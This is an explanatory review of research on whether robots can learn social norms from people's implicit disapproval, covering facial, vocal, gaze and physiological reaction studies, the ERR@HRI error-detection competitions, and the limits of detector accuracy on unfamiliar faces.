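# Robots learning norms from implicit disapproval: faces, gaze, voice and brain signals

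## What would it mean for a robot to learn a norm from a frown?

People often show, without intending to, that they dislike what a robot has done. They frown, freeze, look away or change their tone of voice, and electrodes on the scalp can pick up a response in the brain. Researchers in human-robot interaction have tried since the 2000s to build robots that use such reactions. Most of this work aims to help robots notice their own errors or get better at a task. A smaller part concerns whether a robot can treat a frown as evidence that it broke a social norm, and work out from the frown what the norm is.

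Suppose a delivery robot is carrying medicines to a hospital ward. Three people stand talking in the corridor, with a gap between them just wide enough for the robot, and it drives through. One of them frowns. The robot has touched nobody, it will arrive on time, and its program doesn't forbid what it did, but many people would still say it should have gone round them.

### Norms, failures and feedback

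A norm is a shared expectation about what people should or should not do in a given situation. Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, follow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defined social norms as attitudes of approval and disapproval. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, a test in which AI models must discover the hidden rules of a simulated community, also include other people's reactions in their definition. They describe a norm as a public division of behaviour into permissible and impermissible, which sanctions enforce where physical obstacles do not. A sanction is any response that punishes or signals disapproval of a violation, from a look to a penalty. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024), a study of simulated agents, counts even the expression of an emotion as a sanction.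 In the corridor, then, nothing physical blocks the gap, but a norm forbids passing through it, and the frown is the only visible sign of that norm.

A norm violation is an action that breaks a norm, whether or not the robot carried it out as intended. A technical failure occurs when a robot doesn't do what it was built or told to do. The delivery robot violated a norm without any technical failure. If it had dropped a tray in an empty corridor, that would have been a technical failure but not a norm violation. Giuliani and colleagues found both in 201 videos of people with robots, and observed that norm violations often come from a bad plan and technical failures usually from bad execution. They count any departure from the usual script of an encounter as a norm violation, such as when a robot keeps asking for directions after a passer-by has already given them.

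A norm violation and a technical failure can look alike from the outside. *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of robot failures in a turn-taking game, notes that people facing a robot do not know the technical causes of what goes wrong and judge by their experience of how such encounters should go. If the delivery robot had driven through the group because dirt covered its sensor, the frown would have been the same.

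The pharmacist in the example is a user. The three people talking are bystanders: they are present, but they neither use the robot nor instruct it. If one of them had said to the robot "go round us, please", that would have been explicit feedback, a correction deliberately addressed to the robot. The frown is implicit feedback, a reaction not meant to instruct. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a review (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), instead classes feedback as explicit when it comes through a button, a screen or a touch sensor, and classes much spoken teaching as implicit. For the frown, the person's intention matters more than the channel, because people usually try to be understood when they mean to teach, but not when they are merely reacting.

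### Why researchers want the signal

The attraction of a frown is that nobody has to do anything extra to produce it. Ratings and button presses take attention, and human teachers, Akalin and Loutfi report, give less feedback as training goes on, out of boredom or fatigue. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that people already scowl at robot vacuums and scold automatic doors, and that a machine could learn from this "at no cost to the human". They concede that a reaction will typically carry less information than an explicit lesson of the same length, and may be harder to interpret. (Their phrase also leaves out what it costs people to have a camera on their faces.)

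The other reason is that frowns can teach norms nobody wrote down. Li and colleagues describe a new employee at a care home who must learn where to walk without disturbing the residents, when one may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. No manual lists these norms, so the employee learns them from corrections and disapproving looks, and a care robot there would have to do the same. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023; HRI is human-robot interaction) includes such cases in its classification of errors, as errors that others recognise but the one who errs does not. A robot can detect a dropped tray with its own sensors, but it has no sensor for rudeness, and bystanders, who never agreed to test the robot, are unlikely to fill in a rating form about it.

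### The chain from face to norm

To get from the frown to a norm, the delivery robot has to establish six things:

1. A reaction occurred.
2. The reaction was about the robot.
3. It expressed disapproval.
4. It concerned this action, driving through the gap.
5. The action broke a norm.
6. The norm applies in situations of a certain kind, which the robot can recognise next time.

The robot may miss the reaction. In a hospital, the person who frowns may wear a surgical mask or stand with her back to the camera. Spontaneous expressions can also last less than half a second, and Cui and colleagues warn that software trained only on acted or exaggerated faces has trouble spotting them. Some people hardly show anything. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), a study of people teaching a robot by demonstration, found noticeable differences in how expressive its participants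 were. So the blank faces of the other two people in the corridor are weak evidence that they approve.

Even if the camera catches a frown, the conversation may have caused it. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and analysed 39 visits by 49 people. They studied reactions to robot errors, such as brewing without a cup, rather than to norm violations. Companions, phones and passers-by set off smiles and talk, just as the robot did. People in groups spoke about four sentences a minute that had nothing to do with the robot or its task, compared with 0.1 for people on their own. These people were waiting for a drink, so they had more reason to attend to the robot than three people in the middle of a conversation would.

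A reaction to the robot need not be disapproval either. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. In the hallway, people smiled at 60% of the robot's errors but also, errors aside, in 62% of all visits, so a smile by itself was nearly useless as a sign of trouble. Grimaces appeared only during errors, but at just 21% of them. A frown in the corridor might be a squint at the robot's headlamp. Bremers and colleagues point out that faces also move for reasons such as adapting to light, and they advise researchers to look for correlations between expressions and failures instead of inferring a meaning from the face.

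Suppose the person does disapprove of something the robot did. In the past half minute it rounded a corner, beeped, sped up and drove through the gap. Working out which action prompted the reaction is called credit assignment, and delay makes it harder. Stiber and colleagues found that the first visible reaction came on average 18.8 seconds after a person could first have noticed an error, with a very wide spread. At a metre a second, the delivery robot would have travelled almost twenty metres by then. People probably react faster to a machine that brushes past them than to a missing coffee capsule, but reactions can also come too early, because people sometimes anticipate an action before it is complete.

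Even if a robot correctly identifies which action drew disapproval, that disapproval does not establish a norm. Some of the coffee robot's customers treated things it did by design as errors, such as taking two cups so that the drink would not be too hot to hold. The person in the corridor may have been startled, may dislike robots on wards altogether, or may be in pain. A norm is a shared expectation, so a second frown from somebody else should count for more than a longer frown from the same person.

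The frown also leaves open which norm the robot broke. It could be "do not drive between people who are talking", "do not drive between people", or "stay out of this corridor during visiting hours". The rule may also lapse when the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle argue in *Learning Behavioral Norms* that norms are hard to represent and learn because they depend on context and come with uncertainty. Engineers cannot copy the way people do it, since Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, found no solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms.

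Errors along the chain compound. Suppose each link holds 90% of the time when the links before it hold (a made-up figure, and optimistic for some links). All six then hold with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so nearly half the time the robot learns the wrong thing or nothing. Repetition helps if the mistakes are random, because stray frowns will be spread across all of the robot's actions, while frowns about the gap will recur at the gap. But repetition won't fix mistakes that have a pattern. If people always frown in one spot because they are reading a notice board in bad light, a hundred trips will teach the robot a norm that does not exist.

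### Reward, policy and classifier

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. After an action the robot receives a reward, a number that scores how well things went. It then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. Li and colleagues write the reward of the newcomer in their simulated community as

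R = R_task − λω

where R_task is the score for getting on with its own job, ω is 1 if the community sanctions the action and 0 if it does not, and λ sets how much a sanction costs. Put a detected frown in the place of ω, and the delivery robot will weigh time saved against frowns received. If λ is small it will go on driving through conversations. If λ is large it may wait until the corridor is empty, which also brings the frowns down to zero and has little to do with knowing the norm.

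To fill in ω, the robot needs a classifier, here a program that learns from examples labelled by people to sort stretches of video into "disapproval" and "no disapproval". A classifier's score means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. With two equally common categories, that is 50%. But if people frown at one passage in ten, a program that always answers "no disapproval" is right 90% of the time without detecting any disapproval. Bremers and colleagues therefore recommend balanced accuracy, which averages the scores for each category and would give that program 50%.

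The score also depends on whose faces are in the test. If clips of the same nurse appear in both the training data and the test, a good score may show only that the program has learned that nurse's habits. Testing it on people absent from the training data shows how it would cope with strangers, who are common in a hospital corridor. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) detected robot errors with a neck-worn camera that films the wearer's face from below the chin. In *Why the face?*, they report that their model generalised especially well within the same participants.

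### From smiles as rewards to error detection

People have used facial expressions to teach robots since at least 2007, when Joost Broekens used them to help train a simulated robot in a grid world. Akalin and Loutfi review similar work with physical robots. Nao, a small humanoid, used its teacher's smiles and frowns as reward, but the papers on it discuss the resulting policy only briefly and do not evaluate it. Another robot, Reeti, adjusted its jokes in response to laughter and smiles. Robovie II came closest to learning manners. It varied its distance, eye contact, speed and the pauses between its words and gestures to try to minimise how much people shifted their bodies and how long they gazed at it. Its designers took these as signs of discomfort, but did not ask whether the robot had broken a norm. Akalin and Loutfi conclude that social signals take no extra effort to collect, but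 are noisy and change slowly, so the robot can go a long time without an informative reward.

Much of the later work has the narrower aim of using people's reactions to detect that something has just gone wrong. The classifiers in Bremers and colleagues' review are meant to detect failed conversations, errors in physical tasks or people losing interest. One exception is a 2017 system that used people's head, shoulder and body movement to tell norm violations from technical failures.

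Few studies test the whole chain, and most test one link. Stiber and colleagues describe reactions but don't test learning from them. Cui and colleagues infer rewards from faces, but in tasks that involve no norm. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether AI planners comply with unspoken norms such as giving way and not interrupting, which they might do from what they already know. Li and colleagues test whether models can learn unknown norms, but the models don't have to read faces. A red cross appears at once on any agent that breaks the hidden rule, so a model doesn't have to work out whether a reaction occurred, whom it was about or whether it was hostile. The rules are deliberately arbitrary, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the models face new situations under the same rule. The best model finished its task without a violation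 in 55.3% of the test episodes. The models could sometimes correct themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from seeing others sanctioned, and most of the disapproval a robot could observe in a corridor would be directed at others.

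## How do people react when a robot breaks a norm?

Giuliani and colleagues collected videos from five earlier experiments in Germany and Austria, in which 137 people ordered drinks from a robot bartender, built wooden toys with a robot, gave directions to a robot in the street, or taught a small humanoid to pick things up and move them. In the 201 videos where something went wrong, they found 578 error situations and classed 427 as norm violations and 151 as technical failures.

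The 427 norm violations include more than rudeness, because the definition was broad. It covered both departures from the usual script and wrong social signals, such as a robot not looking at the person it was talking to. In many cases the robot had not understood what somebody said, so the person had to repeat it. A robot bartender that keeps asking for the same order has a speech recognition problem, and it breaks a norm only in the sense that a human bartender who did this would seem rude.

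Two coders independently marked the error situations, and they disagreed partly because one judged technically and the other socially. For example, when a robot said that it had not understood, the first coder saw a speech recognition failure, while the second saw a normal polite reply. Where their markings overlapped by less than 75%, they watched the video again and resolved the disagreement together. They eventually agreed to judge everything from the participant's point of view. The people interacting with the robot probably also differed in how they judged its behavior, since even trained observers who could replay the video did.

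People reacted somewhat differently to the two kinds of error. During technical failures they smiled 0.69 times per situation on average, against 0.46 during norm violations, and laughed 0.33 times against 0.10. They also looked at the experimenter twice as often (0.54 against 0.27), which Giuliani and colleagues interpret as a search for guidance. During norm violations people engaged more with the robot. They looked at its head more often (0.53 against 0.35), and they said and repeated more sentences meant to move the task along, such as their order. Giuliani and colleagues think that people can tell when a failure is purely technical and then stop talking to the machine. That may be right, but they concede that the tasks explain some of the difference, since people answer again when a robot repeats its question. The statistics also slightly overstate the evidence, because they treat the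 578 situations as independent although each person supplied about four of them.

None of these differences looks much like disapproval. Across all the error situations, the coders counted 314 smiles, 124 grimaces and 39 headshakes. Giuliani and colleagues had left out every video without an error, so they could not tell whether people smile more when a robot makes an error than when it works correctly.

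One customer of the bartender suggests that reactions depend on what people believe about the robot. He had already ordered his drink and was watching a friend try to order, while the robot repeatedly asked the friend for his order. He kept smiling, sometimes laughed aloud, and looked back and forth between the two. Then the experimenter announced a system error. The robot went on asking, but the customer stopped smiling and watched the experimenter instead. The robot was behaving as before, but he now had a different explanation for it. This is only one man, though, and his case fits badly with the totals, in which technical failures drew more smiles.

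### Smiles and the people they are for

The presence of other people affected reactions more than the type of error did. When participants could see the experimenter, they laughed 0.22 times per error situation, compared with 0.01 when they could not, and they also smiled, nodded and talked more. People in groups smiled about twice as often as people alone (0.71 against 0.37) and laughed six times as often. Giuliani and colleagues conclude that people do not see a robot as a partner that can read facial expressions, so they direct their expressions at one another.

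Some of the apparent effect of an audience may come from the task. The experimenter was out of sight mainly in the toy-building experiment, where each person worked alone with the robot and had parts on the table to look at.

Stiber and colleagues found the same pattern with their coffee robot, even though no experimenter was watching. People in groups spoke 68.6 sentences per visit, compared with 3.1 for people alone. In groups, 96% of the robot's errors led someone to say something informative about the error, such as what had gone wrong, compared with 15% when the customer was alone. Every member of every group reacted to errors in some way, but not every lone customer did. A robot learning from people's reactions would therefore get much more information from a group than from a lone person, though people in groups mostly talk to each other rather than to the robot.

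The reason people smile when a machine lets them down is less clear. Giuliani and colleagues suspect frustration. They cite *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012), in which people filled out a web form designed to frustrate them and 90% of them smiled. Hoque and colleagues also asked people to recall times they had felt frustrated or delighted and act out those feelings. These acted expressions were much easier for a computer to classify than natural ones. *Exploring Temporal Patterns of Smile*, an MIT Media Lab page on the same line of research, suggests that how a smile unfolds over time may help tell frustration from delight.

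Giuliani and colleagues had no reports from participants about how they felt, so we can only guess that the robots frustrated them. Amusement would explain the smiles at least as well, particularly since people smiled much more when others were present.

### Grimaces, head shakes and freezing

To tell which reactions are specific to errors, researchers need to see how the same people react when the robot works properly. The coffee-robot study and *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016) both allow this comparison, though neither concerns norms. In the second study, eleven people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, one limb at a time. The robot copied the moves, made deliberate mistakes by adding or leaving out some of them, and then asked whether it had got the dance right. Coders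 counted the teachers' facial and body movements as they watched the robot, and sorted the attempts into right and wrong according to the teacher's answer.

| Reaction | Coffee robot: share of 43 errors | Coffee robot: share of 39 visits, errors aside | Dance: average per wrong attempt | Dance: average per right attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 60% | 62% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Laugh | 35% | 33% | not counted | not counted |
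| Grimace (coffee) or frown (dance) | 21% | 0% | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Lowered eyebrows | not counted | not counted | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% | not counted | not counted |
| Head shake | 9% | 3% | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% | not counted | not counted |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% | not counted | not counted |

People visibly reacted to all but one of the coffee robot's 43 errors, but the difficulty is that they also smiled and laughed when nothing was wrong. The table's two columns for the coffee robot are not quite comparable. One counts errors, to which the first reaction lasted about nine and a half seconds on average. The other counts whole visits, which lasted nearly five and a half minutes, and a smile at any point put a visit in the 62%. Smiles were therefore probably much more concentrated around errors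 than the table suggests, and a robot that takes timing into account could learn a little more from them.

The same difference makes it more striking that the coders saw nobody grimace or freeze outside errors in about three hours of video. But the counts are small. People grimaced at nine of the 43 errors (21%) and froze at six (14%), so a robot that waited for a grimace would have missed about four errors in five.

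In the dance lessons, the clearest sign that the robot had made a mistake was a shake of the head. Participants shook their heads in about one wrong attempt in five and hardly ever in a right one. Lowered eyebrows were the next clearest sign. Frowns, which Hayes and colleagues defined as pulling down the corners of the mouth or pressing the lips together, were common in wrong attempts, but there was also one for every five right attempts. Smiles were twice as frequent in wrong attempts as in right ones. Some participants seemed amused by the robot's first mistake and displeased only by later ones.

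Hayes and colleagues thought it pointless to run statistical tests with eleven participants. Three participants showed hardly any of the listed behaviours even when they knew the robot was wrong. Another seemed to disapprove, frowning for several seconds, sighing, closing their eyes, looking away and frowning again, but then told the robot that it had danced correctly.

People looked away more when the dancing robot made mistakes, but less when the coffee robot did. The teacher's job in the dance lesson was to watch the robot, so looking away was perhaps a sign of boredom or irritation. The coffee robot was in a hallway, where passers-by constantly distracted people, and its errors drew their attention back to it. A robot can't use gaze as a sign of disapproval without knowing where the person would otherwise be looking.

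Freezing is harder to interpret. Giuliani and colleagues often saw people stop moving at the start of an error situation, but did not count the cases. They attributed it to stress from the error and from the experimenter's presence. An experimenter can't be necessary, since the coffee robot's customers froze without one. People also hold still when something absorbs them, and a customer watching a robot brew coffee without a cup may just want to see what happens next.

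People took an average of 18.8 seconds to react to the coffee robot's errors, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 36.6 seconds. A few very late reactions must have pulled the average up, and most people probably reacted sooner. Reactions usually began with something involuntary and became more explicit. When the robot did not correct an error, people often reacted again to its consequences, in most cases more plainly. One customer who first said "Oh no" soon explained that the machine would not brew without a capsule. About two thirds of the 135 sentences people spoke about errors gave more information than just that something was wrong.

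Repeated errors changed the reactions again. In the 13 visits with more than one error, customers stepped in to help the robot in 69% and lost interest in 46%, looking at their phones or walking off. People who came back after an earlier error sometimes reacted when the robot got it right ("oh it worked this time"), so a visible reaction can be a response to a mistake the robot made on another day.

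### Robots that cheat, swear and steal

None of this involved a robot clearly misbehaving, so some researchers have made robots misbehave on purpose to see how people react. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) had 80 people in and around Yale University each play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nao, a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. The players were split into four groups of 20, and the robot's behavior differed by group the first two times it lost between rounds 11 and 20. It either cheated by switching its hand to the winning gesture and declaring victory, swore, or told the winner that they still sucked at the game. In the control group, it paused to stretch its hand, which breaks no norm.

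All three violations brought out visible emotion far more often than the stretching did. Players showed amusement significantly more often when the robot swore at or insulted them than when it cheated, and cheating brought out more anger, confusion and surprise. The coders who judged the faces agreed very closely, but Yasuda and colleagues describe only the coders of the written answers as unaware of what the robot had done.

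Cheating also made people talk more. Yasuda and colleagues measured the share of each player's words that fell in the two rounds where the robot did something odd. Those rounds made up 6.7% of the 30-round game, and in the control group they held 6.5% of the words, as one would expect if nothing had happened. In the cheating group they held 35%. The share was 10% in the swearing group and 15% in the insult group, but Yasuda and colleagues could not distinguish either from the control group. The shares varied enormously between players, so some people must have done most of their talking when the robot cheated, while others said nothing then.

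Players may have taken the cheating more seriously because it deprived them of a win. They also rated the cheating robot as less fair and less honest, and were more likely than the control group to describe it as having intentions. Seeing intentions in the robot may partly explain why they argued with it, since people usually disapprove only of someone who could have done otherwise.

If the robot had treated smiles as a reward, it would have learned that people like being sworn at, and in that setting they may well have liked it. Players in a university game could take a swear word from a toy-like robot as a harmless joke, in which case the norm hardly applied. Yasuda and colleagues chose swearing because it breaks norms in many contexts, but in their questionnaire they asked about the robot's character and the players' feelings, not about whether the robot had broken a norm. The players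 also reacted less to the second curse or insult than to the first, perhaps because the robot repeated it word for word. This is a problem for a robot that relies on repetition to distinguish real disapproval from stray frowns, because people may have stopped reacting by the time it has enough examples.

For his University of Waterloo thesis, *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, Lawrence (2023) and his colleagues had 60 people compete in a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Hidden operators partly controlled the robot. Player and robot took turns finding objects in a laboratory, and the players believed they would earn two dollars for each object. The experimenters also told them that other researchers nearby needed quiet. For half the players, the robot broke no norms. For the other half, it broke four, always in this order: it rammed two boxes marked "Fragile" to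 reach an object behind them, ran over its time into the player's turn, made a loud noise when it found something, and took a cup from the player's tray and put it in its own bin.

Lawrence counted the ramming and the theft as breaches of injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of, and the overrun and the noise as breaches of descriptive norms, which concern what people in a place normally do. Everyone noticed the ramming and the theft, and all but two people noticed each of the others. The average severity rating was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 for all four violations, but significantly so only for the noise and the theft. Ratings rose steadily from the first violation to the last. Because the violations always came in the same order, the study can't show whether people thought the theft was worst or had lost patience by then.

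People whose robot broke norms made more audible remarks and showed more anger, surprise and amusement than people whose robot did not. One participant was shocked when the robot hit the boxes but also wrote that "the way the robot knocked the box off was funny". The two groups did not differ in physical responses, but the coders grouped posture, gaze, head gestures and limb movements together, so they could have missed an increase in head shakes alone.

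Lawrence also fitted the participants with a hand sensor that recorded skin conductance, which jumps briefly when a person becomes aroused and sweats slightly, and the variation in time between heartbeats, which tends to shrink with arousal. For comparison, each person first spent four minutes reading a story and four minutes playing a fast game on a tablet. Sensor faults and other technical problems left usable data from only 25 people. In the norm-breaking group, skin conductance jumped significantly more often during each of the four violations than during reading. In the control group, it jumped about as often during the same turns of the hunt as during reading. The heartbeat measure showed a similar trend, but the difference from reading was not significant.

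*Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants' Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, describes the result as elevated stress. "Arousal" is a safer term, because the comparison task meant to produce high arousal was a tablet game, which people presumably enjoyed, and a sudden loud noise would raise anyone's skin conductance whether or not it broke a norm. Some of the anger was probably about losing, since the well-behaved robot could find at most three of its five objects and players in the control group usually won, while the robot that stole often won by a single object. A robot could use a bodily measure of this kind to detect that a person reacted, but not that the person disapproved.

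### Which signals to trust, and for whom

Head shakes, grimaces and lowered eyebrows are the best candidates for signs of disapproval, because people rarely showed them when the robot was doing well. Shock and freezing indicate surprise, which may be pleasant. Smiles, laughter and glances are hard to interpret without knowing who else is present and what the person was doing. Speech is the most informative signal, but people seldom speak when they are alone.

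However, that ranking rests on studies involving coffee and dancing rather than norms. Yasuda and Lawrence did study norms, but their coders recorded emotions such as anger and amusement, and they reported no separate figures for grimaces or head shakes. Giuliani and colleagues counted both, but neither is among the differences they found between norm violations and technical failures. So there is no good evidence yet that a robot can tell from a head shake that it broke a norm rather than had a technical failure.

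All of these people were also users. They had ordered a drink, agreed to teach a dance or sat down to a game, and they watched the robot because they wanted something from it. The closest to bystanders were the pedestrians in Munich whom a robot stopped to ask for directions, but they were then in conversation with it. They appear in only 27 of the 201 videos, and Giuliani and colleagues did not report their reactions separately. In the coffee study, the cameras recorded only people who had stepped over a line of tape and agreed to take part, and Stiber and colleagues did not analyse the reactions of passers-by.

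Lawrence asked participants how severe each violation was and how much it bothered them. The average rating for bother was above the midpoint only for the overrun and the theft, which made the players lose time or money. The battered boxes and the noise were offences against other people, and they bothered the players less, even though the players rated the noise as severe. Someone who sees a robot wrong a stranger may likewise judge it harshly but show little reaction. The three people in the hospital corridor might react more strongly than a witness would, because the robot interrupted their own conversation.

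Bystanders also have company, which makes people more expressive. But they aren't waiting for the robot to do anything, and they have little reason to watch it after it passes. People reacted most plainly to the coffee robot when an error continued and its consequences accumulated. A robot that blocks a doorway might get similar reactions, because bystanders have to stay and deal with it. A robot that cuts through a group is gone within seconds and will probably detect only people's first facial expressions, if they are facing it at all.

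## How well can machines detect disapproval from faces, gaze and voice?

A bystander's frown at the delivery robot may last only a second or two, and the robot has to detect it on the face of someone it has probably never seen. In most public tests, programs have done little better than chance with strangers. They do much better with people who appear in their training data, although some of those scores look inflated. Almost all the tests concern errors in general, so they don't show whether a program can distinguish a reaction to a norm violation from a reaction to a technical failure.

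### From a video to an alert

Most detectors turn video and sound into numbers, divide them into short time windows, and score each window. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) describe a typical detector they built to detect when a conversation with a robot goes wrong.

A camera films the person's face and a microphone records the conversation. OpenFace, a widely used program for analysing faces, converts each of the thirty video frames per second into 43 numbers. Most of them describe action units, coded movements of particular facial muscles, such as lowering the brows. The rest give the head's position and angle and how reliably the software has found a face. Another program, openSMILE, measures the voice a hundred times a second, including its loudness, pitch and small irregularities in both. Speech recognition identifies who is talking, counts their words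 and summarises the content numerically. Other detectors also use gaze direction or body position.

A single frame shows little, so the program analyzes three-second windows, starting a new one every half second. A classifier scores each window for how likely it is to contain an error. Cao and colleagues tried several kinds of classifier, and the best was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. A window counts as an error if its score passes a threshold, which they set at 0.55 for one task to reduce false alarms and at 0.45 for another to catch more errors. They adjusted both thresholds after seeing results on the test data, so the reported results are slightly inflated.

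A longer window gives the classifier more data, but with a three-second window the delivery robot may be three metres past the group in the corridor before it has a result. The camera also can't always see a face. Cao and colleagues filled gaps in their training data with the average value of each measurement. If the delivery robot did the same, it would treat a woman with her back to the camera as having an average expression.

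### Three competitions

The most useful public evidence comes from ERR@HRI, a competition on detecting robot errors that has had three editions. The organisers share recordings of people reacting to robots, or measurements taken from them, and publish a simple baseline detector for teams to beat. They hold back some participants' data for testing, so the scores measure how well a detector works on people it was not trained on.

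*ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) used about 700 minutes of recordings of a robot coaching 23 employees in wellbeing exercises at work. Two annotators marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting or not answering, and when the person looked awkward, which covered confusion, uncertainty, distress and discomfort. Teams in the challenge had to detect the mistakes, the awkwardness, and "interaction ruptures", in which either or both occurred.

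For the second edition, Cao and colleagues used nearly 16 hours of conversations in which 42 people talked with a social robot or a voice assistant, for example to plan a trip or debate capital punishment. One task was to detect when the system behaved differently from how its designers intended. The other was to detect when the person interrupted to correct it. These interruptions are closer to disapproval, but because they are deliberate, they are also closer to explicit feedback than a frown is.

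The third edition, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), gave teams webcam recordings of 45 people watching 46 short films. In 40 films a robot or a person failed at something, and in the other six, the controls, nothing went wrong. Each team's program had to tell from the viewer's face which kind of film was playing. In a second task, 29 people watched films that stopped just before the outcome, and the program had to tell from about two seconds of video whether the viewer expected things to end badly.

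The first two editions include some norm violations, such as a robot interrupting, but the annotators did not label them separately. The films in the third edition show mishaps rather than norm violations.

The table compares each baseline's accuracy with that of a program that always gives the more common answer. The last column shows balanced accuracy for 2024 and 2026, and AUC for 2025. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a window with an error higher than one without. The 2026 accuracies are derived from the published scores for each category.

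| Task | Baseline accuracy | Always giving the common answer | Balanced accuracy or AUC (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: robot mistakes | 71% | 83% | 54% |
| 2024: awkwardness | 73% | 77% | 57% |
| 2024: ruptures | 68% | 66% | 50% |
| 2025: departures from design | 83% | about 89% | 59% |
| 2025: people correcting the robot | 97% | about 97% | 70% |
| 2026: watching a failure | 81% | 87% | 50% |
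| 2026: expecting a bad outcome | 56% | 57% | 57% |

A baseline clearly beat the program that always gives the same answer only on ruptures. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 2025 and 2026 organisers trained their models to give more weight to the rarer category, which lowers accuracy. The last column allows for this, and most baselines there are still within ten points of guessing. The exception is detecting people who correct the robot. The program for that task had data on who was speaking at each moment, so it could have detected somebody talking over the robot without using the face.

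According to the published totals for the 2024 labels, the robot was making a mistake during only about a third of the time that people looked awkward. Some of the remaining awkwardness may have lingered after a mistake. Even so, a classifier that detected awkwardness perfectly would have been unreliable at detecting the robot's mistakes.

### What a macro F1 of 0.502 means

Parreira and colleagues ranked the teams in the 2026 film task by macro F1, and their baseline scored 0.502. The measure starts with one category, say "failure". Precision is the share of clips labelled "failure" that really show a viewer watching a failure. Recall is the share of such clips that the program labels correctly. F1 combines the two:

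F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

The test set had 326 clips, 283 of people watching failures and 43 of people watching controls. The published scores imply that the baseline labelled 298 clips "failure", 259 of them correctly, for a precision of 87%, a recall of 92% and an F1 of 0.89. It labelled the other 28 "control", but only four were controls, for a precision of 14%, a recall of 9% and an F1 of 0.11. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.50. Picking 28 clips at random would find three or four controls on average, so the baseline had learned almost nothing except that most clips showed people watching failures.

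Cao and colleagues also simulated a detector running live, and counted an error as caught if any alert overlapped with it. Their baseline caught 40% of the departures from design and 29% of the corrections, but it also raised 163 false alarms in the first task and 97 in the second. The test sessions came to about three hours, if they were of average length, so in the first task there was a false alarm nearly every minute. The figures fit 34 errors caught out of 86 and nine corrections out of 31. About 17% of the alerts in the first task were therefore right, and about 8% in the second. (Cao and colleagues give two different F1 scores for the second task, 0.29 and 0.13. Only 0.13 fits the other figures.)

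Two competing teams beat the baselines in 2025, and three each beat at least one baseline in 2026. The organisers' papers do not include the teams' scores, and in the 2026 film task a team could beat the baseline and still perform close to chance.

### Familiar faces and strangers

The film task draws on an earlier study. In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) showed the films online to people in several countries and kept 2,452 webcam recordings from 54 of them. They then trained BADNet, a small neural network that judges single video frames. When frames from the same people appeared in both training and test data, it scored between 90% and 96% on precision and recall. When it was tested on a person left out of the training data, two of its three versions did no better than chance. The third averaged 64% over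 four such tests and reached 86% for one person.

The versions differed in how the researchers had labelled the frames. In one, people marked by hand when a viewer seemed to react. In another, the researchers picked random frames from each recording, labelling 60 from before the failure as neutral and 60 from after it as reactions. This method must have mislabelled many frames, because Bremers and colleagues noticed that viewers often reacted early when they could see a failure coming, and that some never reacted. The version that did best with strangers counted every frame recorded during six failure films as a reaction and every frame recorded during the six controls as neutral. A program could then score well on a familiar person by recognising how she sat, or how the light fell, during a particular film.

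The neck-worn camera is another attempt to make faces easier to capture. The wearer first spends five minutes copying a set of facial movements. Software then reconstructs the whole face from the camera's infrared images, as 52 measures of expression and three head angles. Parreira and colleagues tested the camera on 30 people, 25 of whom gave usable data. The participants watched 30 films, ten showing robots failing, ten showing people failing and ten in which nothing went wrong.

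The best detector using this data was right 65.8% of the time with people it had not seen before, against 60.6% for the best one using an ordinary camera and OpenFace. Since 58% of the frames were neutral, always answering "neutral" would have scored nearly as well as the ordinary-camera detector. Detectors that worked directly from the images, without reconstructing the face or measuring its movements, scored 53% and 52%.

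The scores rose to 84.7% for the neck camera and 78.8% for the ordinary one when the program trained on 5% of the wearer's own data, about fifteen seconds per person. But Parreira and colleagues picked that 5% at random from recordings of people watching the same films used in the test, so the program had probably already seen the person during most of them. A robot would instead have to learn a person's expressions first and recognise them later in new situations.

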